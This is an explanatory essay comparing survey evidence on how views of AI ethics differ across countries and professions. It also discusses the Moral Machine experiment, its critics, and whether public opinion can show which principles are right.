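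Sorting people by type described their choices much better than sorting them by country. The Bayesian information criterion, a common measure of fit, penalises a model for each number it estimates, and lower is better. It was 12,403 for a model that treated everyone alike, 12,660 for one that allowed for country and for the medical, financial or educational setting, and 12,148 for one that sorted people into four types. The setting mattered about as much as the country. The value for avoiding harm rose by 0.15 on the model's scale when the AI was medical and by 0.20 when the participant was Australian.

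van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*, asked about a more specific limit on AI. Their team at Google surveyed 5,629 people in 13 countries, and one question was whether any aspects of their culture should never be represented in generative AI tools. The share who said yes ranged from 23% in Mexico to 42% in the United Arab Emirates and 43% in Cameroon, where only 56 people took part. Italy, at 41%, was much closer to the Emirates than to France, at 29%. Between 21% and 36% in each country were unsure. Religion came up everywhere when people explained what they wanted to exclude, while Germans, South Koreans and Americans also mentioned painful parts of their history.

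Survey respondents also chose which three of 19 identities mattered most to their culture. Van Liemt and colleagues report that religion or tradition was in the top three in every country, but in their table it falls just outside the top three in South Korea. The share choosing ethnicity or tribe varied far more, from 12% in Italy to 74% in Indonesia. Some respondents may have answered about another country's culture. For example, one person in the Emirates wanted AI to leave out the pyramids and other Egyptian monuments. The samples also differ in age, since all the Nigerian respondents were under 35.

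*Revisiting the interplay of risks, expected benefits, and ethical implications of AI* (Rahman, Babiker and colleagues) surveyed 323 Arabs from the Gulf states and 316 people from Britain in late 2023. Participants read about a cleaning robot and a smart car, each with a low or high level of automation, and rated their ethical concern from 0 to 10. The averages were as follows.

| Scenario | Gulf | Britain |
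|---|---|---|
| Cleaning robot, low automation | 4.83 | 2.90 |
| Cleaning robot, high automation | 4.48 | 3.05 |
| Smart car, low automation | 5.54 | 5.18 |
| Smart car, high automation | 5.76 | 6.49 |

The Gulf participants were more concerned than the British about the robot but less concerned about the highly automated car. Rahman and colleagues avoid comparing these averages directly because the two groups may use the scale differently. A tendency to give high numbers can't explain the reversal because it would raise the Gulf averages in every scenario. A tendency to choose the midpoint could pull the averages towards 5, but the Gulf answers were more spread out than the British ones in every scenario. Some Gulf participants may still have paid less attention to the differences between scenarios.

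The two groups were more alike in how perceived risk related to ethical concern. In both, people who saw more risk had more concern, with correlations of about 0.46 to 0.67. Rahman and colleagues conclude that cultural variation was modest. They also say that expected benefits weaken the link between risk and concern when the stakes are high, but the positive interaction terms in their tables imply that expected benefits slightly strengthen it.

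*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024), a Stanford University study, found much larger differences on some questions. It compared 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people. Participants rated, on scales from 1 to 5, how important it was for people to control an AI and to feel connected to it. They then chose one description of an ideal AI from each of nine pairs. In one pair, 82% of the Chinese participants and 24% of the European Americans preferred an AI with feelings and emotions.

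The groups were closest on control, the topic most like a principle in the frameworks. The Chinese average was 3.72 and the European American average was 4.21, so both groups thought control was important. On connection, the Chinese average was 3.81, the African American average 3.13 and the European American average 2.61. A survey that reported only national averages would not show the half-point gap between the two American groups.

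The table below compares the share of variation that lies between groups for different questions. The figures for the 13-country survey are calculated from its published percentages. The same method would give about 5% for the ISSP, instead of the 6% shown.

| Question | Groups | Share between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Worry about jobs, comfort with driverless cars and robot surgery (Bautista and colleagues) | 29 countries | 5–7% |
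| Should AI never represent some aspects of your culture? (van Liemt and colleagues) | 13 countries | about 1% |
| Is religion or tradition one of your culture's three most important identities? (van Liemt and colleagues) | 13 countries | about 5% |
| Is ethnicity or tribe one of them? (van Liemt and colleagues) | 13 countries | about 15% |
| How important is control over AI? (*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*) | 3 cultural groups | 5% |
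| How important is connection with AI? (*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*) | 3 cultural groups | 17% |
| How much capacity to influence people should AI have? (*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*) | 3 cultural groups | 33% |

The between-country share for views of AI varies by question, even within one sample. Among the same 5,629 people, it was 1% on one question and 15% on another. The Stanford figures are high partly for reasons unrelated to the topic. The researchers chose groups they expected to differ, and the Chinese participants were younger, more often male and higher on the income scale, although the differences remained after adjusting for this. The 33% also comes from adding up nine answers, which cancels out much of the noise in each. For the individual answers, the share works out at about 11% to 25%.

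### Why do countries differ?

Researchers have attributed the national differences to culture, institutions, income and experience with AI. These factors are hard to separate because rich countries are often also Western, democratic and well educated. In *WEIRD?*, Howell (2025) compared a 2023 survey of 31 countries with measures of each part of the acronym (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). In countries with more education and higher incomes, people were less likely to say they understood AI, would trust it or expected it to change things. Views were also less positive in countries that were more "Western" or had stronger democratic institutions.

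Howell explains the differences mainly by institutions. In WEIRD societies, people rely on laws and regulators when they deal with strangers, while people elsewhere rely more on family, friends and their community. A new technology without visible rules would therefore worry people more in a WEIRD society. Howell infers that regulating AI might reassure people there even if it didn't make AI safer. People in countries with weak institutions might also like AI because they prefer a precise algorithm to a corrupt or inconsistent official. A patient who usually has to bribe a clerk for a hospital bed could reasonably welcome a computer that assigns beds.

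This is plausible, but 31 countries are too few to separate the effects of traits that usually occur together. A correlation between national averages also doesn't show that richer or better educated people within a country are less positive. Howell's inference about regulation needs other evidence, such as surveys from before and after a country adopts an AI law.

Trust in institutions is different from their quality. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that enthusiasm about AI is correlated with trust in one's own country to regulate it. This is compatible with Howell's result, because people can distrust institutions that work fairly well. But trust alone can't explain the ranking of countries. Only 22% of Greeks trusted their country to regulate AI, compared with 44% of Americans, yet Americans were among the most concerned people in the survey.

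Income fits the broad pattern better. The most positive countries in Public First's survey were Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil, where people may hope that AI will bring economic growth. But there are exceptions. Japan and South Korea are rich, yet people there are relaxed about AI, and Finns were much less worried about its effect on jobs than Filipinos were.

The evidence on experience is also mixed. In the survey by van Liemt and colleagues, 48% of respondents in both India and Nigeria said they were quite familiar with generative AI, compared with 24% in the United States and 17% in France. This suggests that familiarity makes people more positive, although people who already like AI are also more likely to try it. Japan doesn't fit this pattern, because only 9% of respondents there were quite familiar with generative AI. In the Stanford study, the Chinese participants reported the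 least familiarity with AI but wanted the most connection with it, and the differences between groups remained after adjustment for familiarity.

The Stanford researchers attribute their results to culture. They argue that European Americans see the individual as the main source of influence, so they want to control AI, while Chinese people see themselves as part of an environment that influences them, so they are more open to an active AI. A pilot study supported the claim about cultural beliefs, finding that European Americans were more likely than Chinese participants to want people to influence their environment. But the researchers measured these beliefs and views of AI in different people, so they couldn't check whether individuals who held the beliefs also had the predicted views. The Max Planck study's results don't fit a simple contrast between East and West, since Indians and Saudis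 were as fearful as Americans or nearly so.

Culture is also a poor explanation for rapid changes in concern about AI. Pew found growing concern in some countries in 2026, but deep assumptions about the self are unlikely to shift in a year or so. News, products and layoffs can change much faster. Culture could still explain why some countries start from a higher level of concern.

The ISSP data could help test these explanations. Bautista and colleagues estimated the between-country share with a model that had no explanatory variables. Researchers could add people's income and education, national wealth, and trust in government, and see how much of the 6% remained. The remainder would be an upper limit on the part that culture explains independently of those factors, because it would also include translation errors and anything else the model left out.

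## How much do views of AI ethics differ between professions?

Principles leave the details to the people who apply them, mostly in a few occupations. Practitioners, whose job is to build, test, manage or deploy AI systems, turn a principle such as fairness into code and tests. Legislators and lawyers turn it into rules. Nurses, clerks and patients are affected by the results. At the invented hospital, a developer might decide that predictions go to the patient's phone by default, months before any nurse sees the system. If developers and nurses think differently about ethics, they may interpret the same principle differently, even if they all come from the same country.

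Researchers have studied AI practitioners much more than nurses or clerks, who usually appear in surveys only as part of "the public". Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published from 2019 to August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants. Most examined how practitioners deal with ethics at work, and only four compared how important practitioners consider different principles. Deng and colleagues report that privacy came first in all four. Fairness and transparency were also near the top in two of the four, but ranked below principles such as safety and accountability in the other two.

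### Differences between roles

Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in 2024 for *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, the largest comparison of roles. About three-quarters had experience developing AI. The respondents included developers, managers, testers, security specialists, researchers and requirements analysts, who write down what a system has to do.

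Among those with experience, 92% were at least somewhat familiar with privacy as a principle of AI ethics. Democracy and the rule of law was the least familiar of the nine principles, at 76%. Managers knew the principles best, while security specialists were the least familiar with most of them, though not with privacy.

Role accounted for only 2.9% of the variation in how familiar people were with the principles, but 15.5% of the variation in how often they said they considered ethics at work. If we picked one person from each of two random roles, as we did earlier with countries, the person from the role with the higher average would be more familiar with the principles about 55% of the time, and would say they considered ethics more often about 63% of the time. These estimates are rough because they are based on only six groups of roles.

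What people count as considering ethics can also depend on their role. Among testers, 92% said they considered ethics at least occasionally, compared with 75% of requirements analysts, but testers gave little attention to most individual principles except privacy. People in different roles also look for bias in different ways. About two-thirds of testers checked results for vulnerable groups, one of the less common methods among developers.

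These findings rely on what people say about themselves. Most (68%) said they considered ethics "always" or "often", but one AI researcher said of the ethics statements that accompany papers, "Honestly I lie". The researcher reused the same two sentences each time to say that the work posed no risk.

### Practitioners, lawyers and the public

Some of the widest gaps between practitioners and the public concern consent. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public in 2025, mostly in Europe. In the survey, 31% of practitioners and 4% of the public were in favour of allowing companies to train AI on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders. Most people in both groups were against it, including 64% of practitioners.

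An earlier American survey, *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022), covered more principles. After removing inattentive participants, it had 516 of the 743 people recruited to match the US census, 140 of 175 AI practitioners, and 607 of 755 crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, such as labelling data for AI. Participants chose the five most important of 12 values, rated some of the values for particular AI systems, and said which of two values should win in a conflict.

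The public chose safety most often (76%), and more than 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often than the public did, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often. Crowdworkers mostly agreed with the public.

Practitioners rated fairness 0.06 lower and accountability 0.10 lower than the public did, on what appears to be a scale from 0 to 1, after adjustment for characteristics such as sex, race and politics. Their choices of five values from a list might suggest that they care more about fairness, but such choices, like rankings, do not show how much a person cares about each value.

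These differences in ratings are small. Fairness ratings were 0.18 lower for a system that recommends films than for one that assesses loan applications, a gap three times as large as the one between practitioners and the public. The respondents' group, the type of system and all the personal characteristics together explained only 7 to 15% of the variation in ratings.

*Are We Aligned?* (2025) tested how language models rate the importance of similar values and found that their ratings were generally closer to the practitioners' than to the American public's. A company that used a model to stand in for the public might therefore get answers that reflect its own staff's priorities instead.

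Khan, Akbar and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics*, compared the views of practitioners and "lawmakers". Most of the lawmakers seem to have been practising lawyers, whom the team found through law forums, so the study offers little evidence about legislators. The 99 respondents, from 20 countries, judged 21 principles. Both groups ranked transparency first, and the correlation between their rankings was 0.819, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

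Khan and colleagues point to fairness as a difference, since it ranked fifth among the lawyers and seventh among the practitioners. But these ranks count tied principles as a single place. If every principle with more support is counted, fairness was joint 12th for the lawyers and joint 18th for the practitioners. Even this larger gap depends on very few answers, because 21 of the 29 lawyers supported fairness, and if two of them had answered differently, it would have been joint last among the lawyers.

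The number of practitioners is also unclear. The results table gives 52, but subtracting the 29 lawyers from the 99 respondents leaves 70. Fairness was supported by 72% of lawyers, and by 75% of practitioners if there were 52 or 56% if there were 70, so we can't tell from the study which group supported it more. Deng and colleagues also appear to include this survey among the four in which privacy came first, although six principles had more support than privacy among its practitioners.

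Machine learning researchers and the public differ more over who should control AI than over which problems matter. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) compares a 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at two leading conferences with a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. Both groups ranked data privacy, mass surveillance and the safety of self-driving cars among the five most important of 13 issues. The largest gaps were elsewhere, as these averages on a scale from 0 to 3 show.

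| Question | Researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| How important is it to manage the risks of US–China competition over AI? | 1.77 | 2.52 |
| How much do you trust the US military to shape AI in the public interest? | 0.73 | 1.56 |
| How much do you trust the United Nations to do so? | 1.74 | 1.06 |

The figure for the military covers only researchers working in the United States, which makes that comparison fairer than the other two. Researchers from many countries answered the question about the United Nations, so their greater trust could reflect nationality as much as profession. The wording of the trust questions also differed slightly between the surveys. Still, researchers and members of the public who agree that AI should respect privacy may disagree sharply about which institution should enforce it.

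### Why might professions differ?

Views of AI ethics may differ between professions because people with certain values choose certain jobs, because jobs change people's values, or because people in different jobs share the same values but know different things. All three explanations could be true at once.

Some evidence suggests that views differ between professions partly because of who works in them. In the survey by Jakesch and colleagues, 52% of practitioners described themselves as liberal, compared with 26% of the public, and liberals were more likely to choose fairness. This difference in political views accounted for about 27% of the gap between practitioners and the public on fairness. Women and Black participants tended to give higher ratings, and their smaller share among practitioners accounted for about 15% of the gap in overall ratings, which were lower among practitioners.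 Most of both gaps remains unexplained.

Even the explained part may be weak evidence of who becomes a practitioner. Of the 175 practitioners, 156 responded to an open call on Twitter. If liberals were more likely to see the call or answer it, the sample would be more liberal than the profession.

People's work could also shape their views. Loakman and Lin suggest that self-interest may explain the gap on copyright, because asking permission is slow and expensive, and practitioners can gain from releasing products sooner. More than 120 of the studies in the review by Deng and colleagues describe companies that put other work ahead of responsible AI. But employers can also make practitioners more aware of AI ethics. Some practitioners said they first realised it mattered when their company introduced a policy on it, and many in Europe credited data protection law.

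Pressure at work may change what people do without changing what they believe, as with the medical staff in Nanjing who favoured telling patients but left the decision to families. The results from Baldwin and colleagues fit this pattern, since role was more closely related to practice than to knowledge. A simpler explanation is that only some job descriptions include ethical checks.

The evidence that views differ with knowledge is mixed. In the American survey, people who said they knew more about machine learning didn't rate any value significantly higher or lower. People who said they knew more about user research, the study of how people use products, gave higher ratings to four of the seven values. They may have learned to see products from the user's side, or people who already did so may have chosen that work. People rated their own knowledge in both fields.

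Knowledge may matter more for questions about what AI can do. Loakman and Lin found that 74% of the public, but only 32% of practitioners, strongly believed that AI can't be creative. Practitioners know that a model can produce sentences absent from its training data, and some may count that as creativity. But practitioners can know how a model works without knowing how to make it fair. Deng and colleagues describe some who tried to remove bias by deleting people's sex from the data. This can fail because other details, such as medical history, often reveal a person's sex.

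To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow people from before they chose a career. Suppose students rate the importance of patient consent from 1 to 5, and future developers average 4.0 while future nurses average 4.2. Five years into their careers, the developers average 3.6 and the nurses 4.3. Of the 0.7 gap, 0.2 existed before they entered their professions and 0.5 appeared afterwards.

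The 0.5 difference could come from what people learned or from the pressures of their jobs. To help distinguish the two, researchers could teach a random half of a group of nurses how prediction systems work and how often they fail, then ask the whole group about consent. If the lesson moved nurses' answers most of the way towards the developers', knowledge would be a good explanation. If it had no effect, researchers could look next at incentives and workplace habits. They could also compare people who were hired as developers with similar applicants who were narrowly rejected, since both groups wanted the job.

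No study in this literature comes close to that design. The closest in the review is Vaast (2025), who interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. They felt that AI ethics had come to be treated as more important. But all of them were already practitioners in 2020, and the whole field changed over those three years, so the interviews can't show how the job affected their views.

### Does profession or country explain more?

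Baldwin and colleagues collected data on both region and role but calculated the share of variation only for role. They also tested whether familiarity with the principles differed by region and by role. The difference was statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold for region but not for role. However, the regional difference wasn't significant at the stricter threshold the team used because it was running many tests. Such tests also don't show which difference is larger.

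Their most detailed comparison of one profession across regions covers requirements analysts. Privacy was a priority for 67% of those in North America and 89% of those in Europe. Elsewhere it came third, behind democracy and the rule of law (63%) and preventing harm (50%). The percentages fit groups of only 15, 9 and 8 people, so this apparently large regional difference is based on few answers. In the smallest group, one changed answer would move a result by 12.5 points.

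The survey by Zhang and colleagues gives better evidence that people in the same profession still differ by country. Researchers who had been undergraduates in China rated the importance of managing US–China competition at 2.26, while those who had been undergraduates in Europe rated it at 1.59. That gap of 0.67 is nearly as large as the 0.75 gap between researchers as a whole and the American public. But the question is about rivalry between two countries, so nationality should matter more here than it would for privacy.

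Researchers' assumptions can also affect how they describe such differences. A review by Deng and colleagues summarises a study by Di (2023), in which American practitioners worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while Chinese practitioners hoped it would reduce income gaps between regions. The review treats the Chinese answers as a sign of low awareness of responsible AI. Yet China's national principles and UNESCO's text both cover geographical inequality, so both groups seem to have been thinking about fairness, with different inequalities in mind.

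Existing data can't settle whether profession or country matters more, partly because occupations are unevenly spread across the samples. Suppose that the average rating for privacy is 4 in country A and 3 in country B, whatever a person's job. A survey reaches 80 developers and 20 nurses in A, and 20 developers and 80 nurses in B. The averages for the two professions are then

developers: 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.8

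nurses: 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.2

The survey would show a gap of 0.6 between professions even if they had exactly the same views within each country. Real samples are uneven in this way. Baldwin and colleagues had 201 participants from North America and 16 from Asia, and only nine of the 161 studies in the review included anyone from Asia. Eryilmaz's survey, with about a dozen people per country, was too small to separate the influence of profession from that of country.

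The other difficulty is that most practitioners in these studies were volunteers. Baldwin and colleagues recruited their participants online and required most of them to be fluent in English and to use AI every week. Brazilian developers who meet those conditions may resemble Canadian developers more than other Brazilian developers do, so the sample could make countries look more alike than they are. When a survey compares such volunteers with a sample matched to the census, differences that seem to come from profession could also come from the volunteers' interest in AI ethics.

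The same question can mean different things to different professions, just as it can in different languages. A developer may read "fairness" as equal error rates for different groups, while a nurse may read it as giving every patient enough time. Interviews in *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) suggest that practitioners' decisions depend on how they reason as well as on which values they hold, and a list of ratings can't show how they reason.

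A crossed design, with the same occupations sampled in every country, would solve the problem of uneven samples. Researchers might choose 12 countries and survey 100 people in each of five occupations: AI developers, nurses, hospital managers, lawyers and shop workers. That would take 6,000 people, which is feasible, since O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in a single profession. The team would draw names at random from professional registers and staff lists, and test the questions in each occupation as well as each language. It could then divide every answer into parts:

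answer = overall average + country + occupation + combination + individual

The combination term covers cases where the effect of profession on people's views depends on their country. For example, developers might hold similar views everywhere, while nurses' views differ between countries. Asking only whether profession or country matters more would then miss the main finding.

If answers have a standard deviation of 1, the average for each group of 100 would have a standard error of 0.1, and the difference between two groups would have a standard error of about 0.14. Samples of this size could detect many differences between nurses in two countries, but a gap of 0.28, which is typical for worry about AI, would be borderline. The difference between two countries in the gap between nurses and developers would have a standard error of 0.2, so only differences of about 0.4 or more would stand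 out from sampling error.

The choice of occupations would affect the result, just as the choice of countries does. People in five jobs at one hospital would probably differ less in their views than a soldier, a priest and a programmer. The same job title can also cover different duties. A nurse in one country may explain test results to patients every day, while a nurse in another leaves all such conversations to doctors. Researchers would need to record what people do at work, or they might mistake a difference in duties for a difference in culture.

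## Can a survey show which principles are right?

Suppose researchers carried out the crossed survey of 6,000 people perfectly, and found that 85% of respondents in every country and occupation accepted some principle for AI. The result would still be a descriptive claim. The managers of the invented hospital want to know what they ought to do, and the argument they would like to make has a gap in it:

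1. Most people in this society accept X.
2. Therefore X is right.

The first statement can be true when the second is false, as happened wherever most people accepted slavery. More data on opinion can't change this. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that combined preferences are still facts, and that people may base their preferences on "mere personal desires and prejudices". The managers need a further premise that connects acceptance with rightness. Relativism provides one, but people who reject relativism can use others.

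### Four ways to bridge the gap

A premise of this kind should give a sensible answer when a majority accepts harm to a minority. Suppose the hospital's system misses many illnesses in the 6% of patients who speak a minority language. Because the hospital gives early appointments to the patients the system flags, minority-language speakers would get fewer appointments than they do now. Fixing this would delay the system by a year. In a survey, 85% of patients want to turn it on immediately and 15% want to wait.

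If whatever most people accept is right, then it is right to miss these illnesses and the 6% have no complaint. Few people believe that, and many democracies protect some rights from an ordinary majority. Jaques (2019), in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, gives the example of the US Constitution's protections for minorities. A more modest view is that majorities have the authority to decide. That authority may make a decision legitimate, but a voter can accept that parliament was entitled to pass a law and still think it unjust. A questionnaire also lacks much of what gives a vote its authority, such as a campaign beforehand and a chance to reverse the result later.

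Consent makes some acts permissible that would otherwise be wrong, such as surgery. But people can consent only for themselves, or for someone who has authorised them to. The 85% can accept the system's risks to their own health, but not its risks to the patients whose illnesses it misses.

Respect for autonomy, meaning people's control over their own lives, has the same limit. It supports asking each patient who should hear her prediction, but it doesn't justify letting some patients decide how well the hospital looks after others. It also gives little guidance when everyone's choices affect everyone else. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found that people approved of driverless cars that would sacrifice their passengers for the greater good, and wanted others to buy them, but preferred to ride in cars that protected passengers. If all owners chose their own settings, pedestrians would be in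 more danger.

The remaining premise is that widespread moral intuitions are evidence of what is right. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) defend a version of it in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*. They think an intuition can help justify a moral view, especially if people in different cultures share it, but not if it turns out to come from prejudice or bias. In the hospital, most of the 85% gain from an early start, which would explain their answer whether or not it was right. Answers from people in another city, who have nothing to gain, would be better evidence. This premise passes the test because it allows the majority to be wrong, but it also means that a percentage shows very little unless the managers know why people answered as they did.

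### The Moral Machine experiment

The best-known attempt to measure moral opinion about AI worldwide is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports the results.

The site showed visitors a driverless car about to crash and asked, "What should the self-driving car do?" Visitors answered by clicking on one of two outcomes. In one dilemma, the car's brakes have failed. If it stays on course, it will kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it will kill the man, woman and boy inside.

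Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and two focused on each of six contrasts: men and women, young and old, fit and overweight, high and low social status, humans and pets, and more lives and fewer. The software also varied whether the car had to swerve, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Each group had one to five characters from a cast of 20, which included doctors, executives, a homeless person, a criminal, a baby in a stroller and a dog. About 26 million dilemmas were possible.

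The site went viral, and according to Awad and colleagues, more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories used it, in ten languages, and made 39.61 million decisions. But these people chose to visit, and the sample was skewed towards men in their 20s and 30s. Savulescu and colleagues are reassured because many thousands of people outside that group also took part, and because none of the six personal characteristics that the site asked about reversed any preference. This partly addresses the skew in age and sex, but not any bias from characteristics that weren't recorded, such as those that made people want to take part.

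People most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The young were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than the old, which means that people choosing between the two spared the young about three times out of four. People had weaker preferences for sparing those who were crossing legally, those of higher status, the fit, and women.

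Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries that had at least 100 respondents. They gave each country a score on all nine preferences, standardised the scores and used an algorithm to group similar countries. It produced three clusters:

- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
- The Eastern cluster contains Japan, Taiwan and other East Asian countries, along with mostly Muslim countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
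- The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

The preferences for the young and for people of higher status were both much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had stronger preferences for women and the fit, and a weaker one for humans over pets. All three clusters gave about the same weight to crossing legally. Because the scores were standardised, the clusters show how countries differ from one another, and countries in different clusters can still make the same choice in most dilemmas.

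Some preferences varied with social conditions. For example, people in countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more. Awad and colleagues suggest that regularly encountering inequality may influence people's moral preferences. If so, a preference for high-status characters is poor evidence that executives' lives matter more, however many people share it.

### What the critics say

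The dilemmas are unrealistic, as Awad and colleagues acknowledge. They leave no uncertainty about who everyone is or who will die. Jaques points out that nobody can tell a person's social worth by looking, and that engineers consider such crashes extremely rare. Awad and colleagues answer that people should agree on rules in advance however rare the crashes are, and that cars will often have to divide smaller risks between road users. A car that gives a cyclist more room, for example, may move closer to oncoming traffic. But a choice between certain deaths may be a bad guide to how people would share out small risks. Some later work, such as *Goodness behind a wheel*, tests moral judgments in more realistic traffic simulations.

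Visitors also could not say that the car should ignore age, sex or status. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested how much this mattered with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned about half of them to a forced choice between two groups. When the choice was whether cars should kill men to save women or the reverse, 87.7% chose to save women. The other participants could also choose to treat both groups equally, and 97.9% did so when the groups were men and women. About 80% did so when the groups differed by age.

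In their reply, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected that the third option was attractive partly because it left out the word "kill". When Bigman and Gray reworded it in a second study, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, although 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender. The Moral Machine team also had unpublished data from 585,531 users who had moved sliders to show how much each characteristic should matter, with equality at the midpoint. Most of the strong preferences, including the one for the young, also appeared in these data, but on status the most common answer was to treat everyone equally rather than to favor people of high status.

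Each slider started at a position estimated from the user's earlier choices, which could have influenced the answer. On status and gender, the methods consistently show that many people reject discrimination when given the option. On age, the public seems to want cars either to favour children or to ignore age, depending on the question. A policymaker who wanted to follow public opinion on age would first have to decide which question measured it.

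Jaques' main objection is that each dilemma describes a single crash, but a car's program is a policy that applies to every crash. A rule that spares children rather than the elderly may seem kind in one crash. In a supermarket car park full of cars that follow it, Jaques argues, children could run about safely while old people risked their lives to buy groceries. The example exaggerates, because a car with working brakes would stop for both, but the general point is right and applies to the hospital too. A patient may think it harmless for a nurse to tell one worried son, but object to a rule that lets nurses tell any son who calls. Researchers can partly address this problem by asking people about the rule and describing its likely effects.

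Others object to treating preferences as guidance at all. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used data from 1.3 million Moral Machine users to model each person's preferences, then combined the models so that a car could choose between outcomes. In *The Immoral Machine* (2019), the philosopher John Harris attacked programming cars from public preferences, and Savulescu and colleagues quote him calling it "outrageous in the extreme". *Machine Ethics* compares this approach to a school that teaches children to imitate the majority. Some popular choices are plainly ones that no regulator should adopt. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, gave the example of saving dogs over criminals in Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*.

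The Moral Machine team says it never proposed this. In *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, published in Behavioral Scientist, its members write that nobody should code the preferences directly into cars or translate them directly into policy. They want policymakers to know public opinion, use it to break ties when experts disagree, and prepare for the reaction when they overrule it. For example, a German government commission decided in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between people by age. The 2018 paper doesn't say that Germany should change this rule, but it warns of a backlash the first time a car sacrifices children. Still, the critics had some reason for their reading, because the same paper ends with the hope that communities will decide what is right and have machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences".

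### Reflective equilibrium

If moral opinions are fallible evidence, someone has to weigh them against other moral considerations. Many philosophers do this by reflective equilibrium, a method that the American philosopher John Rawls outlined in 1951. A person starts with general principles and considered judgments about particular cases, those made calmly, with the relevant facts and without obvious bias. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, she revises whichever she has less reason to keep, and continues until her principles and judgments support one another.

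Suppose a hospital manager starts with the principle that only the patient may hear the prediction about her. The manager is also sure that a nurse does nothing wrong by telling the eldest son when his mother has asked for this. So she keeps that judgment and changes the principle to let the patient decide who hears. She then thinks of a frightened old woman who has made no request, and feels that it would be cruel to tell her anything. If the manager learns that most patients in that position want to know, she might keep the principle and give up the judgment. In "wide" reflective equilibrium, she would also consider background theories, such as what medicine has found about the effects of bad news.

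Critics worry that prejudices can be coherent with one another, and that two people who start from different judgments may reach different equilibria. Survey data can help a little with both problems. If the manager finds that nearly everyone else rejects one of her judgments, she has a reason to re-examine it.

Savulescu and colleagues give surveys a larger role. In their procedure, researchers first check that answers don't depend on wording, order or mood, that respondents understood the question and had time to think, and that the sample represents the population. Citizens' juries can add more detailed discussion. Policymakers and other deliberators then compare the opinions that pass these checks with the main ethical theories, and give more weight to opinions that more of the theories support.

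Savulescu and colleagues compare the Moral Machine's results with three moral theories. Utilitarians, who want to maximise well-being, would save more people rather than fewer. So would contractualists in Rawls's tradition, who ask what rule people would choose if they didn't know whether they would be passengers or pedestrians. A strict Kantian, who refuses to trade some people's rights for the good of others, might toss a coin. Since two theories and a large majority of the public favour saving more lives, there is a strong case for letting that preference shape policy. None of the theories supports saving women over men, so policymakers should ignore that preference however popular it is. Savulescu and colleagues think the theories may justify favouring a 10-year-old over an 80-year-old, but perhaps not over a 20-year-old.

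This is a sensible way to take public views into account without simply adopting them, but the result depends heavily on which theories the deliberators include. All three come from European and American philosophy. A Confucian theory that stressed respect for elders might change the conclusion about age, and it would fit the Eastern cluster's weaker preference for the young. The theories also aren't independent of each other. Savulescu and colleagues mention a study in which people who imagined not knowing their own position often chose as a utilitarian would, so agreement between utilitarians and contractualists may be weaker evidence than it seems.

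### What surveys are good for

A survey can reveal harms that nobody in charge had thought of. If a few patients write that they fear their employers will see the predictions, the managers should investigate, whether 2% or 60% of patients share the fear. For finding such harms, an open question to a small, unrepresentative sample may be more useful than a precise percentage.

Researchers can also test whether people understand a principle. The hospital could describe its consent rule to patients and then ask them what a nurse should do when the eldest son calls. If half the patients wrongly think signing the form lets him hear the result, their consent isn't informed, even if 95% say they approve of the rule.

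Surveys help to predict what people will accept or obey. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans about 100 uses and treatments of AI. They could predict the average acceptability of each very accurately from how many people thought it risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability. Such predictions would help a company anticipate resistance, but they wouldn't show that the public was right. For example, participants tended to accept shutting down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to continue existing, but whether this would wrong the AI depends on what the AI is like, not on how many people accept it. Predictions can also fail because people don't always act the way they say they would. Savulescu and colleagues cite studies using virtual reality and real decisions about animals,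 in which people's answers to hypothetical dilemmas understated their willingness to sacrifice some to save more.

When several options are permissible, public preference can be a good reason to choose one. In *Computational ethics*, Awad, Levine and colleagues discuss programs that match kidney donors with patients. Different sets of matches can achieve the maximum number of transplants but help different people, and the public's views could help to choose between them. Even then, the public's preferred rule needs checking. Awad, Levine and colleagues warn that a rule favouring patients in better general health might disadvantage the poor, who are more likely to have other illnesses. The hospital has easier choices of this kind, such as whether to deliver predictions by letter or in person.

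### Whose views should count?

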